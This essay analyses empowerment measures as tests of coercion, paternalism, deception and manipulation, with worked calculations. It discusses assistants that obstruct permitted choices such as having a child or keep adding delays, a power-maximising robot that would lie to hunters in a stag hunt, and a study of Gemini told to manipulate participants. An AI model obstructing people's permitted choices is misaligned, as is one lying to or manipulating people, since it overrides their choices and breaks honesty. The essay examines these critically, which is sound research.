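In another of Nozick's cases, which Zimmerman discusses, the baseline does determine whether empowerment rises or falls. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. Before, the addict could buy or not buy, and do the task or not, which makes four combinations. Now the addict can't get the dose without doing the task, so three remain, a loss of 0.42 bits. But if the baseline is what the dealer morally ought to do, and the dealer ought to sell nothing, the addict starts with only two combinations, doing the task or not. The dealer's offer then adds a third, a gain of 0.58 bits.

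Nozick counts the dealer's proposal as a threat. When the moral and predicted courses of events conflict, he uses whichever one the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the moral course, and the addict prefers the predicted one. This gives plausible answers, but it makes the test depend on the recipient's preferences, and the test was attractive mainly because it didn't need them. Preferences alone are also a poor guide to coercion. Most customers would prefer free electricity, but a company that threatens to cut off people who don't pay isn't normally coercing them.

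Wertheimer's moral baseline avoids this, because nobody is entitled to free electricity. But his other condition, that the victim has no reasonable alternative, depends on what the threat is meant to make them do. The threat of a beating may leave someone no reasonable alternative to signing a contract but still leave them a reasonable alternative to committing murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer accepts several baselines and thinks the right one depends on what is at issue. A lawyer can work with a test that varies in these ways, but it doesn't give an auditor a single number.

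Zimmerman objects that moral baselines reverse the explanation of why coercion is wrong. People think coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. But if A coerces B only when A has already violated B's rights, the earlier violation fully explains the wrong. For example, a dispute about whether employers coerce workers would only be a dispute about whether capitalism is just. Zimmerman would rather ask what B could have had if A had not interfered. A robbery victim could have kept both the money and their life, and most wants not to face the choice at all.

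### Coercive offers

This approach requires Zimmerman to accept that some offers are coercive. He calls the slave-owner's proposal an offer because it would leave the slave better off than the beating that is otherwise certain. He counts it as coercive because the slave would strongly prefer to be free, freedom is feasible, and the owner actively prevents it.

To show why prevention matters, Zimmerman describes an island with two factories, both with terrible jobs. The owner of one kidnaps a worker from the mainland, abandons the worker on the beach, and returns the next day to offer a job as an alternative to starving. The other factory's owner had no part in the kidnapping but makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces.

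If the measurement starts on the beach, where the worker can only starve, either offer alone raises the number of outcomes from one to two, so the test counts both owners as helping. But suppose the worker had eight outcomes on the mainland. Measured from there, the kidnapper's conduct as a whole reduces the worker's empowerment from 3 bits to 1, while the other owner's offer still counts as a gain. This result is close to Zimmerman's own answer, but it requires records from before the kidnapping and does not account for the exploitation.

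Feinberg also holds that offers can be coercive, but for a different reason. He judges coercion mainly by how much pressure a proposal puts on a person's will, so a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce even if the person making it did nothing to make the recipient vulnerable. This is hard to accept because it would mean that a job offer becomes more coercive as the salary rises, even though the recipient can turn it down and be no worse off than before.

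The best argument against the whole category of coercive offers is that the coercion comes from something other than the offer. The *Coercion* entry suggests that the dispute may be mostly verbal, because the worker is coerced by whatever keeps them from a better position. Carter adds that offers normally increase what people are able to do, and that anyone who values liberty should be alarmed by a theory on which adding options takes freedom away. He allows that a person may still accept an offer unfreely. In the film *Indecent Proposal*, a millionaire offers a married couple an enormous sum if the wife will spend the night with him. The offer lets the couple do more than before, whether or not they would be acting freely if they accepted.

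On this view, the kidnapping was coercion and the job offer was exploitation, which seems the clearer description. It also fits the test, because counting the offer as a gain does not excuse the kidnapping. But the view is harder to apply when the act that makes someone vulnerable is not itself wrong.

Zimmerman imagines two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and then offer to accept a guilty plea to possession. One has strong evidence, brings the charge on its merits, and only later thinks of offering a deal in return for information. The other knows the evidence is weak and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into pleading guilty. Zimmerman tentatively holds that only the second offer is coercive. Both suspects have the same choice between a trial and a plea, but the one who receives the coercive offer is more likely to be acquitted at trial.

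## When does taking options away help?

People sometimes help each other by taking options away. A friend hides a drunk driver's keys, or a bank holds a customer's savings until a date the customer chose. Such cases count against two of the four claims: that help always raises empowerment, and that lowering empowerment is always coercion. One defence of the test is that empowerment was measured over too short a time, since injury and death remove more options than missing keys do.

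### The drunk driver's keys

Suppose B has been drinking. With a car, B can reach eight places tonight, two of which are also within walking distance. If A takes the keys, B's empowerment for the evening falls from 3 bits to 1. Suppose B would certainly drive if A left the keys, with a 1% chance of dying in a crash, and has 6 bits of empowerment on each later day B is alive. Leaving B the keys then lowers B's expected empowerment by 0.06 bits on each later day. After 34 days, this adds up to more than the 2 bits B loses that evening if A takes the keys. Over a year, taking the keys gives B a net gain of about 20 bits on average.

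Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant built on their measure to weigh the power an object gives a person now against the power the person might lose later by using it to hurt themselves. The assistant would hand the object over only if harm was unlikely. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

A longer horizon is not enough by itself. The original measure assumes the best possible spread of actions, and B can do everything with the keys that B could do without them, including walking or staying put. Having the keys therefore can't lower the maximum, however long the horizon. The sum above favoured A only because it added up B's empowerment on later days along a forecast of what B would actually do, much as Yang and colleagues did for their bystanders. The defence therefore depends on a prediction that B will choose badly, and someone who wants to restrict another person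 can usually come up with one.

There is an exception when B can't reliably carry out its decisions. Salge and Polani describe an agent that tends to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but doesn't jump. If its movements are unreliable, it stays back from the edge because it might fall. Similarly, someone very drunk may decide to sleep on the sofa but end up driving anyway. Taking their keys may then raise even the original measure, because they can now reliably choose the sofa.

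The larger worry is that this defence justifies too much. If B can expect 40 more years at 6 bits a day, B has 87,600 bits to lose. A should then stop B from doing anything that adds only 2 bits today and carries a risk of death above 1 in 43,800, which might well include a day's climbing. Salge told the World Economic Forum (2017) that people don't want to be "oppressively protected by robots". If A discounts the future so that each day counts 1% less than the one before, the bits at stake fall to about 600 and the threshold rises to roughly 1 in 300. A would still take the drunk driver's keys but would leave most climbers alone. However, whoever sets the discount rate is then deciding how much risk other people may take with their own lives.

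Even a convincing gain in B's empowerment wouldn't rule out coercion. If A pulls the keys out of B's hand, A is using force to control what B does, though most people think A should do it. The test can't classify this as both help and coercion, because it defines help as an increase in B's empowerment and coercion as a decrease.

### Menus that are too long

Plain empowerment never counts a long menu against anyone, as long as each item leads to a different outcome. Goal-attainment power can, because it allows for mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants one of k options and chooses with precision β, meaning that they are e^β times as likely to pick the one they want as any particular other one. Their chance of success is

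C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and the effective number of attainable goals is k × C². With a precision of 2, the person favours the wanted option over each other one by a factor of about 7.4.

| Options | Chance of getting the wanted one | Effective number of attainable goals | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2.13 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
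| 20 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 0.65 | 4.32 |

Goal-attainment power is highest when the menu has about e^β − 1 options, which is six here. Cutting the menu from 20 options to six raises goal-attainment power by 0.44 bits and lowers empowerment by 1.74 bits, so the cut counts as helping by the first measure but not by the second.

The result from the measure that allows for mistakes depends heavily on the decision to square each chance of success. With an exponent of 1, the effective number for the same three menus would be 1.76, 3.58 and 5.60, and would keep rising as options were added. With an exponent of 1.5, the best menu would have about 13 options.

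Cutting the menu can also raise measured empowerment while making B less likely to get what B wants. Suppose B wants one particular item out of 20, and A cuts the menu to six without knowing which. The item survives the cut 30% of the time, and B then picks it 60% of the time, so B gets it 18% of the time, compared with 28% on the long menu. Because of the squaring, A can score higher by making a few goals reliable and the rest impossible, and B's goal is probably among the rest. A would do much better to organise the long menu. With all 20 options still available, clear headings or a search box that doubled B's precision to 4 would raise the effective number of goals to 11.

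Some obstruction can also increase goal-attainment power, for the same reason. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do one of two things but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the person's capability for each goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once. If the robot asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers don't match, this rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces capability more than catching the remaining errors increases it. A robot that maximised plain empowerment would have no reason to ask, since that measure doesn't include the person's mistakes.

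### Locks that people ask for

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it, and tells them to ignore any order to untie him. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested one with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that locked their deposits.

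Customers chose to lock the account until a particular month or until the balance reached a particular amount, and couldn't change this afterwards. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so customers got nothing extra for the restriction. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and nobody used them in the first six months.

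Of the 710 customers, 202 opened an account, and 167 of these also paid for a money box to which only the bank had the key. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in a control group. The difference was only 411 pesos, about $8, but the average includes everyone who turned the account down. Some of the effect may have come from naming a savings goal, as the researchers acknowledge, or from the visit by the bank's marketers, which the control group did not receive. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to sign up, which is some evidence that the lock itself attracted people.

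The test gives a different result for the bank depending on when the measurement starts. The offer gave customers one more thing they could do with their money, so measured from before the offer, it looks like help. But if a customer signs up, then changes her mind in March and asks for her savings back, the bank won't return them, so measured from March, it looks like coercion. She may well have more money and more options when the lock ends. As with the car keys, though, this doesn't count in the lock's favor under plain empowerment, because she could also have left the money alone in an ordinary account.

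Goal-attainment power does better here because it takes into account how people would really behave. Without the ropes, Ulysses can't both hear the song and get home, because once he hears it he will steer for the rocks. The ropes let him do both, though they prevent most other things he might do with his hands.

Restricting a person's access to their own savings can also protect the money from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods, such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances, after being offered a locked account of their own. A plausible explanation is that a husband can't press his wife to hand over money that she can't withdraw.

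People who ask for a commitment product may still choose a bad one. In a later Philippine trial, which Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* summarises, clients promised to pay in fixed instalments and set their own penalty for defaulting. Bank savings rose a great deal on average, but a client who sets a heavy penalty and then can't keep up the payments has to pay it. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that runs and reviews trials of anti-poverty programmes, looked at 12 randomised evaluations covering 21 such products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

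### Having a child

The earlier example of a couple who decide to have a child comes from Myers and colleagues, who treat such cases as perhaps the main risk of their own method. Having a child leaves the family with far fewer options for holiday destinations, but the researchers don't want assistants to "stymie" families who make that choice.

Suppose a couple could choose among 16 holidays each year without a child, but only four with one. Having a child would reduce their empowerment by 2 bits a year, and counting more years would only increase the loss. A child also makes new things possible, and a broad enough description of the world might include enough of them to make the total change positive. But it would be strange for an assistant to require that result before booking the couple's clinic appointment. People also marry, take religious vows and put their savings into a house, partly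 because they want to stop choosing.

An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment would have reason to get in their way, because it would prefer that they always be able to have a child but never have one. The agent at the top of the cliff treats falling the same way, which makes sense because nobody wants to fall. But the hovering copilot treated landing that way too. Counting options doesn't distinguish a fall from a landing or a child, so the assistant would have to find out what the couple want.

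Heitzig and Potham's robot would be less of a nuisance because it would eventually obey. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, since obeying ends the person's chance to change their mind, but if it never obeyed, the person could never get what they asked for. In their worked example, however, the robot commits to obeying before the person has decided. An assistant that could reconsider at every request might keep deciding that another delay was worthwhile.

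### Options that are better not to have

An extra option can hurt even someone who chooses well and could ignore it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, which the seller can see, and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying even $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them. The house therefore sells for $16,000, unless the seller refuses out of spite or gets the third party to cancel the bet. Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks so much that the members would reject a lower offer.

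Schelling also describes a buyer whose agent is not authorized to pay more than $16,000. Suppose the possible prices are $16,000, $17,000, $18,000 and $19,000. A seller who knows the agent can pay $19,000 will insist on that price, so an unrestricted agent can pay $19,000 or walk away, while a restricted agent can pay $16,000 or walk away. Each has 1 bit of empowerment, so the test does not detect the $3,000 saving. If the analyst ignores the seller's tactics and assumes the seller would accept any of the four prices, the restriction looks like a loss of 1.32 bits.

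The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extended the point beyond bargaining in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). John Rawls had argued that people need not use a liberty they don't want. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, reports Dworkin's reply that a liberty given to everyone can still be unwelcome to someone who never uses it. For example, a person who would never pollute a river has good reason to object when all the neighbours gain the freedom to pollute it.

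J. David Velleman builds on both writers in *Against the Right to Die*. A night cashier is better off unable to open the safe, because the ability makes the cashier worth robbing. The test can handle this case if the model is good enough, because the robbers are part of the cashier's surroundings and even plain empowerment can reflect the danger they bring to the shop.

Velleman's example of a dinner invitation is harder for the test. Before the invitation, the only possible outcome is that B misses the dinner without having to refuse. Afterwards B can attend or refuse. B's empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1, so the test counts the invitation as help. But B may prefer attending to refusing, and prefer not being invited to both. In that case the invitation replaces B's best outcome with two worse ones, and B is worse off whichever one B chooses.

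Velleman applies this argument to assisted dying. He believes some people are morally entitled to help in dying, but opposes giving every patient a formal right to choose it. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that patients never choose wrongly. Even so, a patient with the option can no longer stay alive by default. Others may see the patient's survival as a decision and expect reasons for it, and relatives who carry the burden of care may find those reasons weak. A patient could rationally choose to die under this pressure and still have been better off without the option. Velleman compares this to duelling in an honour culture, where men had reason to accept a challenge only because others could see them refuse.

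Having the option to die can also help. A post on the BMJ website argues that it benefits even people who never want to use it, because knowing they have a way out can transform how they face illness and decline. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, a reply to Velleman, cites Brittany Maynard, a terminally ill American, and says the option gave her back a sense of agency. Both the harm and the benefit seem real, and which is larger probably depends on the patient and the family. Under the test, however, the option adds the same one bit of empowerment for everyone. This counts against the first claim, that a gain in empowerment is always help.

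### What consent changes

Someone who distrusts paternalism can accept most of these examples and still think that the test should flag restrictions. People who restrict others tend to believe they are helping, and the forecasts they rely on are often self-serving. If the test flags them, they only have to explain themselves, which the friend with the car keys can do in one sentence. Options may also be worth more than people assume. *Do we have too much choice* argues that further increases in choice are possible and desirable, contrary to philosophers who think that well-off people in rich countries have about enough.

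This reply seems right for an auditor, who can ask B what happened before judging. But the auditor can't tell from the size of the loss which flags matter, since halving the options is a 1-bit loss however many there were. The reply works less well for an assistant trained to raise empowerment, which acts on the number without asking anyone. Flagging losses also misses the dinner invitation, which the test records as a gain.

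Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic. A paternalist withholds options because people might use them badly, whereas he would withhold one because offering it does harm. He also says that valuing autonomy can mean either respecting a person's capacity to decide, which limits what others may do to them, or giving them as many effective options as possible. Empowerment measures something close to the second, while consent belongs with the first.

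Consent explains why the bank in Mindanao didn't coerce the customer who changed her mind in March. She had set the terms herself, knowing she might regret them, and the bank did what she had asked. If it had locked an ordinary account without asking, she would have lost the same options but would have had a serious complaint. Likewise, a drunk friend who said at the start of the evening "don't let me drive home" has little to complain about when A keeps the keys, even if the friend now demands them back.

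An auditor could include consent in the test by measuring B's empowerment from just before B agreed to a restriction and treating the restriction as one of the outcomes B could bring about. The locked account then counts as an option the bank gave its customers, and an account frozen without the customer's permission still counts as a loss.

This repair has two limits. First, A may be unable to ask for consent without causing the harm, since asking whether B would like to be invited is nearly as awkward as inviting B. Second, the agreement has to be genuine. A robbery victim also agrees to hand over the wallet, and measuring from before that agreement would count the robbery as something the victim chose. To exclude the robbery, the auditor must already know that the victim was coerced, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

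## What happens to a person's options when they are deceived or their desires are changed?

An agreement can also fail to be genuine because someone lied to get it or manipulated the other person into wanting what was offered. Both can leave everything outside that person's head unchanged. Plain empowerment then stays the same too, because it depends only on what follows from each action. Other measures do better only if they take account of what the person believes and wants.

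### Two buttons and a liar

B is in a hall with two buttons. The left one opens a door to a garden, and the right one opens a door to the street. Each button has a label, which B trusts. B is equally likely to want the garden or the street. A can change the labels but not the wiring.

A could lie in at least three ways: always swapping the labels, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to swap them, or asking where B wants to go and putting the label for that place on the street button.

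| Labels | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Information B's goal carries about the outcome (bits) | Effective number of attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arranged so that B always gets the street | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Empowerment is 1 bit throughout because each button still opens its own door. Effective empowerment falls only when A steers B to the same button every time. It would fall in the same way if A gave honest advice that always led B to the street, as the example of the two roads showed.

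The fourth column gives the mutual information between what B wants and where B ends up. This measure does not detect a consistent lie. If the labels are swapped, B always ends up in the wrong place, but anyone who sees B in the street can still infer that B wanted the garden. Labels that are right 10% of the time give 0.53 bits, the same as labels that are right 90% of the time.

This result makes some sense. B can easily recover from a consistent lie by learning to press the other button, whereas no rule would help B with random labels. But being able to learn this helps B little if it gets only one try.

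The effective number of attainable goals falls under all three lies. With honest labels, B is certain to reach whichever place it chooses, so the number is 1² + 1² = 2. With swapped labels B would reach neither, which gives 0, and with random labels B would reach each half the time, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Goal-attainment power is the base-2 logarithm of this number, which would be minus infinity for swapped labels. Heitzig and Potham's full framework avoids this because B has always attained at least one goal already. If that goal is being in the hall, it adds 1 to each number, and goal-attainment power is 1.58 bits with honest labels, 0 with swapped ones and 0.58 with random ones.

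These figures depend on a model in which B trusts the labels. If the analyst instead assumes that B knows the wiring, the effective number is 2 in every row, and the results no longer show the effect of the lies. An auditor therefore has to find out about a lie before using the measure to calculate how much it reduced B's options.

A comment under *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* proposes a test much like the one in the fourth column. If someone would have bought blue shoes no matter which shoes they originally wanted, they were probably manipulated. Another commenter objects that a shop assistant might truthfully say, "We only have blue shoes in stock."

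The objection is a good one against judging a single situation, but weaker against measuring a change. A customer who might want red or blue shoes is told that the shop has only blue ones. If this is true, the customer can attain one of the two goals both before and after hearing it. If there are red shoes in the back room, the statement reduces the attainable goals from two to one. The auditor still has to check the back room to tell these cases apart.

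### Do false beliefs remove options?

A defender of the test could say that plain empowerment counts the wrong options. If B would never press the right button because of its label, B doesn't have that option in any sense that matters. A prisoner who wrongly believes the cell door is locked will stay inside as long as one whose door is locked.

The measure could account for this by counting the options the person believes they have. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, calculated from the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the effects the agent expects.

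They illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. It can also visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it visits the cue, the two arms look the same, so it has only two distinguishable choices (an arm or the cue), which is 1 bit. Afterwards, it expects a different result from each of its three actions, which is 1.58 bits.

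Wilson and colleagues sum this up as "knowledge is power". But the cue only revealed where the cheese was, and someone who already knew that would have calculated 1.58 bits from the start. They gave their agent accurate beliefs and did not test a false cue. A false cue would raise subjective empowerment by the same amount if the agent believed it, and the agent would then walk confidently into the shock.

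Subjective empowerment has the same problem in the two-button example. B trusts the labels and so expects to control which door opens, which makes B's subjective empowerment 1 bit whether or not A is lying. If a friend warns B that the labels are unreliable, B expects that either button could open either door, and subjective empowerment drops to 0. The test would therefore miss A's lie and classify the friend's honest warning as coercion.

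Counting the options a person believes they have works better in some cases. In Garnett's example of the chip in B's heart, neither B's life nor the options B believes are available change on the day the chip fails. But an assistant that maximised believed options would have reason to tell people comforting lies about what they can do.

Wilson and colleagues say the ideal would be "true empowerment", meaning what the agent can actually do given its mistakes and preferences, but that they lack a workable definition of it. Goal-attainment power is probably the closest available substitute. It uses B's beliefs to predict which button B would press for each goal, and the real wiring to work out the result. On this measure, false beliefs can remove options, as the defender claims.

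How much B loses depends on whether B can discover the deception in time. Suppose B can walk back into the hall and try the other button. Each press or walk back takes one step, and the discount is 0.9 per step. With honest labels, B's capability for each goal is 0.9. With swapped labels, B arrives after three steps instead of one, so the capability falls to 0.9³, or 0.73. B now loses 0.61 bits because of the lie. If the street door locks behind B, the loss is far larger.

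An electrician who accidentally swaps the labels reduces B's goal-attainment power exactly as much as A does by deceiving B. If the labels fall off and B has to guess, the effective number of attainable goals is 0.5, the same as when A tosses a coin. A fall in this measure is therefore no better evidence of deception than a fall in plain empowerment is of coercion.

Some lies do not reduce a person's goal-attainment power. Suppose the labels are honest, but A tells B that the roses in the garden are in bloom when the garden has no roses, and B goes to see them. B can still reach both the garden and the street, as before the lie, and could never have seen roses in bloom. So B's goal-attainment power is unchanged, even though B is in the garden only because of the lie.

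An analyst could handle this by adding "go wherever is nicer" to the list of goals. If the street is nicer, A's lie stops B from achieving that goal. But then someone has to decide which place is nicer for B, and the measure was supposed to avoid such judgements. Much ordinary fraud works like the lie about the roses. The seller of a fake painting doesn't divert buyers from a genuine one, and there may be no genuine one for sale.

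### Changing what someone wants

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preference, or adopts goals". Goal-attainment power can reflect damage to how a person reaches decisions, but not a change in what they want.

Irving, for example, might make Tonya doubt her judgement, which would lower her precision in Heitzig and Potham's model of imperfect choice. If months of belittling reduce it from 2 to 0.5, her effective number of attainable goals on a menu of two falls from 1.55 to 0.77, a loss of 1 bit. A phobia or an addiction could show up similarly if it stopped her from acting on goals she still had.

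Now suppose B loves gardens, and A mocks people who love gardens until B wants the street instead. The labels are honest and B chooses as reliably as before. Empowerment is still 1 bit and the effective number of attainable goals is still 2, and both will stay the same even if B's new contempt for gardens lasts for life.

This follows because the measures don't require anyone to know what the person wants, which is also what made them attractive. Under Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, a person's power may depend only on how many goals the person could attain and how reliably, not on which goals those are. B's actual goal doesn't appear in the formula, so replacing it can't change the result.

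For the same reason, the measure does not wrongly indicate coercion when A changes B's mind honestly. If A tells B that there is a wasps' nest in the garden, B might want the street from then on. Effective empowerment could classify this as coercion, whereas goal-attainment power does not change. Goal-attainment power can't distinguish the warning from the mockery, but that distinction is hard for anyone to draw, and Byrnes doubts in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a principled version of it exists.

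The drawback is that the test can miss even the most extreme changes of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term "global manipulation" for reprogramming all or most of someone's beliefs and desires, for instance through indoctrination and conditioning. Philosophers usually think this deprives the victim of free will, but the test detects no change if the victim can still act on any goal as well as before.

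Advertising is a milder example. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", and compared the consumer to someone whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone. The test can't help settle this dispute, because a person with a sudden passion for orange squash can buy the same things as before. It also doesn't detect nudges, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, because a nudge by definition leaves all the options open.

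Goal-attainment power doesn't depend on what a person wants, which may be an advantage when it is an assistant's objective. An assistant rewarded when people get what they want can increase its reward by making them want things that are easy to supply. An assistant that maximises goal-attainment power gains nothing directly from changing anyone's desires. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* similarly proposes an AI system that knows how its actions will affect people's decisions but ignores this when choosing what to do. An assistant that maximises goal-attainment power could still gain indirectly from changing people's desires, because some changes also lead them to keep more options open. An auditor checking whether an assistant has manipulated someone, however, needs a measure that responds to manipulation.

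Including the person's actual desires in the calculation doesn't obviously help. Wilson and colleagues describe a footballer who could kick the ball anywhere but is standing in front of an open goal. The footballer's "actual" empowerment, which takes into account the wish to score, is small because only one kick makes sense. By this measure, B has 0 bits when certain of wanting the garden, and still has 0 bits after A makes B equally certain of wanting the street.

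Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. When B can reach both the garden and the street for certain, the weighted number is 1 whatever the weights, so A's mockery still doesn't change it.

When B can't reach both, the weighting can make the test worse. Suppose A has bricked up the garden door, and there is a 90% chance that B wants the garden. B can reach only the street, so the weighted number is 0.1. A then changes B's desires until there is a 90% chance that B wants the street. The number rises to 0.9, a gain of 3.17 bits, and the test counts this as help. Reconciling someone to a loss can be kind, but here A caused the loss, and the test would credit A for making B content with what is left.

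### Manipulation in conversation

A March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues gives some idea of what this kind of influence looks like in practice. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation and distinguish both from coercion. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in all.

Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a proposed policy or on which of two invented health supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Participants then rated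 their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The table gives the percentage of participants who changed sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
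| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Compared with reading the cards, talking to the model that was told to manipulate multiplied the odds of changing sides by 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in public policy and 1.42 in health. In the finance experiments, 62% of participants who talked to this model put some of an extra bonus into the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

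In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or actions in these conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

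The percentages for tactics are rough because another language model counted them, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. The percentages for changed opinions are more reliable, but they don't measure how many people the model manipulated, because a good argument can also change someone's mind. The researchers call this outcome "persuasive efficacy" for that reason. Part of the model's advantage over the cards may come simply from having a conversation.

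The empowerment test gives the same result for every participant, because everyone could put the final marker anywhere on the scale and could sign or refuse to sign. If the scale has 101 positions, the opinion alone accounts for 6.66 bits, whether the person had read cards or spent several minutes with a model trying to make them feel guilty. The test correctly doesn't classify any of this as coercion, but it also can't distinguish the conversations from one another, so an auditor who relied on it would have nothing to report.

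Goal-attainment power would detect only some of the eight tactics. False urgency misleads people about how long an option will last, which could keep them from reaching a goal they would otherwise have reached. Making people doubt their own perception could lower their precision. But guilt, one of the three most common tactics in the conversations, mostly changes how much a person wants to support a policy, and someone who feels guilty about opposing it can still do so.

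### Empowered in a bad situation

*Who's in Charge?* avoids these problems because its broader definition of disempowerment refers to people's beliefs, value judgements and actions, not to their options. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower them by convincing them that the forest is scrubland, by pressuring them into putting the economy first, or by drafting a public comment that misstates their view. In each case the person could have submitted a different comment, but they still count as disempowered because the definition explicitly concerns outcomes, not capacities.

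In some of the conversations the paper analyses, users asked an assistant what to say to a romantic partner and appear to have sent its messages word for word. Some later regretted this and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". Other users came to believe conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed, and acted on them. Nothing had prevented these users from writing their own messages or checking the theories, so a count of their options would show no loss.

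This definition covers both lies and changed desires, but an auditor needs much more information to apply it, namely what is true, what the person values and whether a new judgement is really the person's own. The researchers could seldom observe people's values or later actions in the transcripts, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

The definition also can't serve as a test for coercion. It allows a prisoner to be empowered within the limits of prison if they understand their situation and act on their own values. A robbery victim who knows the gun is loaded, values life above money and hands over the wallet would seem to be empowered too.

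## Can manipulation leave a person with more options?

B packs boxes in a warehouse. She likes the job and keeps putting off her answer to a college that has offered her a place on an electricians' course. Her friend A thinks she is wasting a good chance and tells her that the warehouse dust is damaging her lungs. The dust is harmless, but B believes A, resigns and takes the course.

The lie about the roses didn't change B's options, but this one widens them for years. Suppose B could get any of four jobs without the training and any of 16 with it, but has time for only two of the four during the one-year course. Compared with what would have happened if A had said nothing, she loses 1 bit of empowerment that year and gains 2 bits in each later year. Over ten years, the net gain is 17 bits, so the test classifies the lie as help.

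As with the drunk driver's keys, the gain depends on a forecast, in this case that B would otherwise have let the offer lapse. The objective of Heitzig and Potham's robot would include the gain, because it combines people's power at each later moment of the future the robot predicts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation includes a similar case. A teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her and makes her better at reflecting on her own choices.

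### The stag and the hare

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot built on their measure might deceive people to empower them. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if true beliefs would let them attain less. They think this could happen when people need to coordinate, or when each person's sensible choice leads to a poor result for the group. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't analyse it formally.

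Suppose B and C go hunting. Either can always catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each expects the other to go after hares, so each helps hunt a stag only one time in five. If the only goals are a hare and a stag, and there is no discounting, each hunter's effective number of attainable goals is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04.

A robot now lies to B and C, telling each that the other has promised to hunt the stag. Each then joins nine times in ten, and the effective number rises to 1² + 0.9² = 1.81, a gain of 0.80 bits for each hunter. If they decide independently, the lie also lowers the chance that a particular hunter goes after the stag alone and comes home with nothing, from 16% to 9%.

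This lie doesn't raise empowerment in the original sense. Each hunter has 1 bit before and after the lie, because a hunter who comes home with nothing has clearly not gone after hares. Goal-attainment power does worse here than empowerment, though it did better with the swapped labels.

The measure again uses people's beliefs only to predict what they will do, not to determine whether they succeed. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) treats people's beliefs about one another in the same way. C's false belief brings C to the hunt, and C's presence actually improves B's chances. Each hunter therefore gains from the lie the robot told the other.

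The robot could instead bring the two hunters together and let them make a real agreement. If this raised the chance of joining to 0.8, each hunter would have 1.64 effective goals, so the lie would still score 0.14 bits more. Heitzig and Potham's robot maximises its objective only softly, so it sometimes picks the lower-scoring action. With the settings from their grid experiment, and if only this hunt counted, it would choose the lie about 1.7 times as often as the honest meeting.

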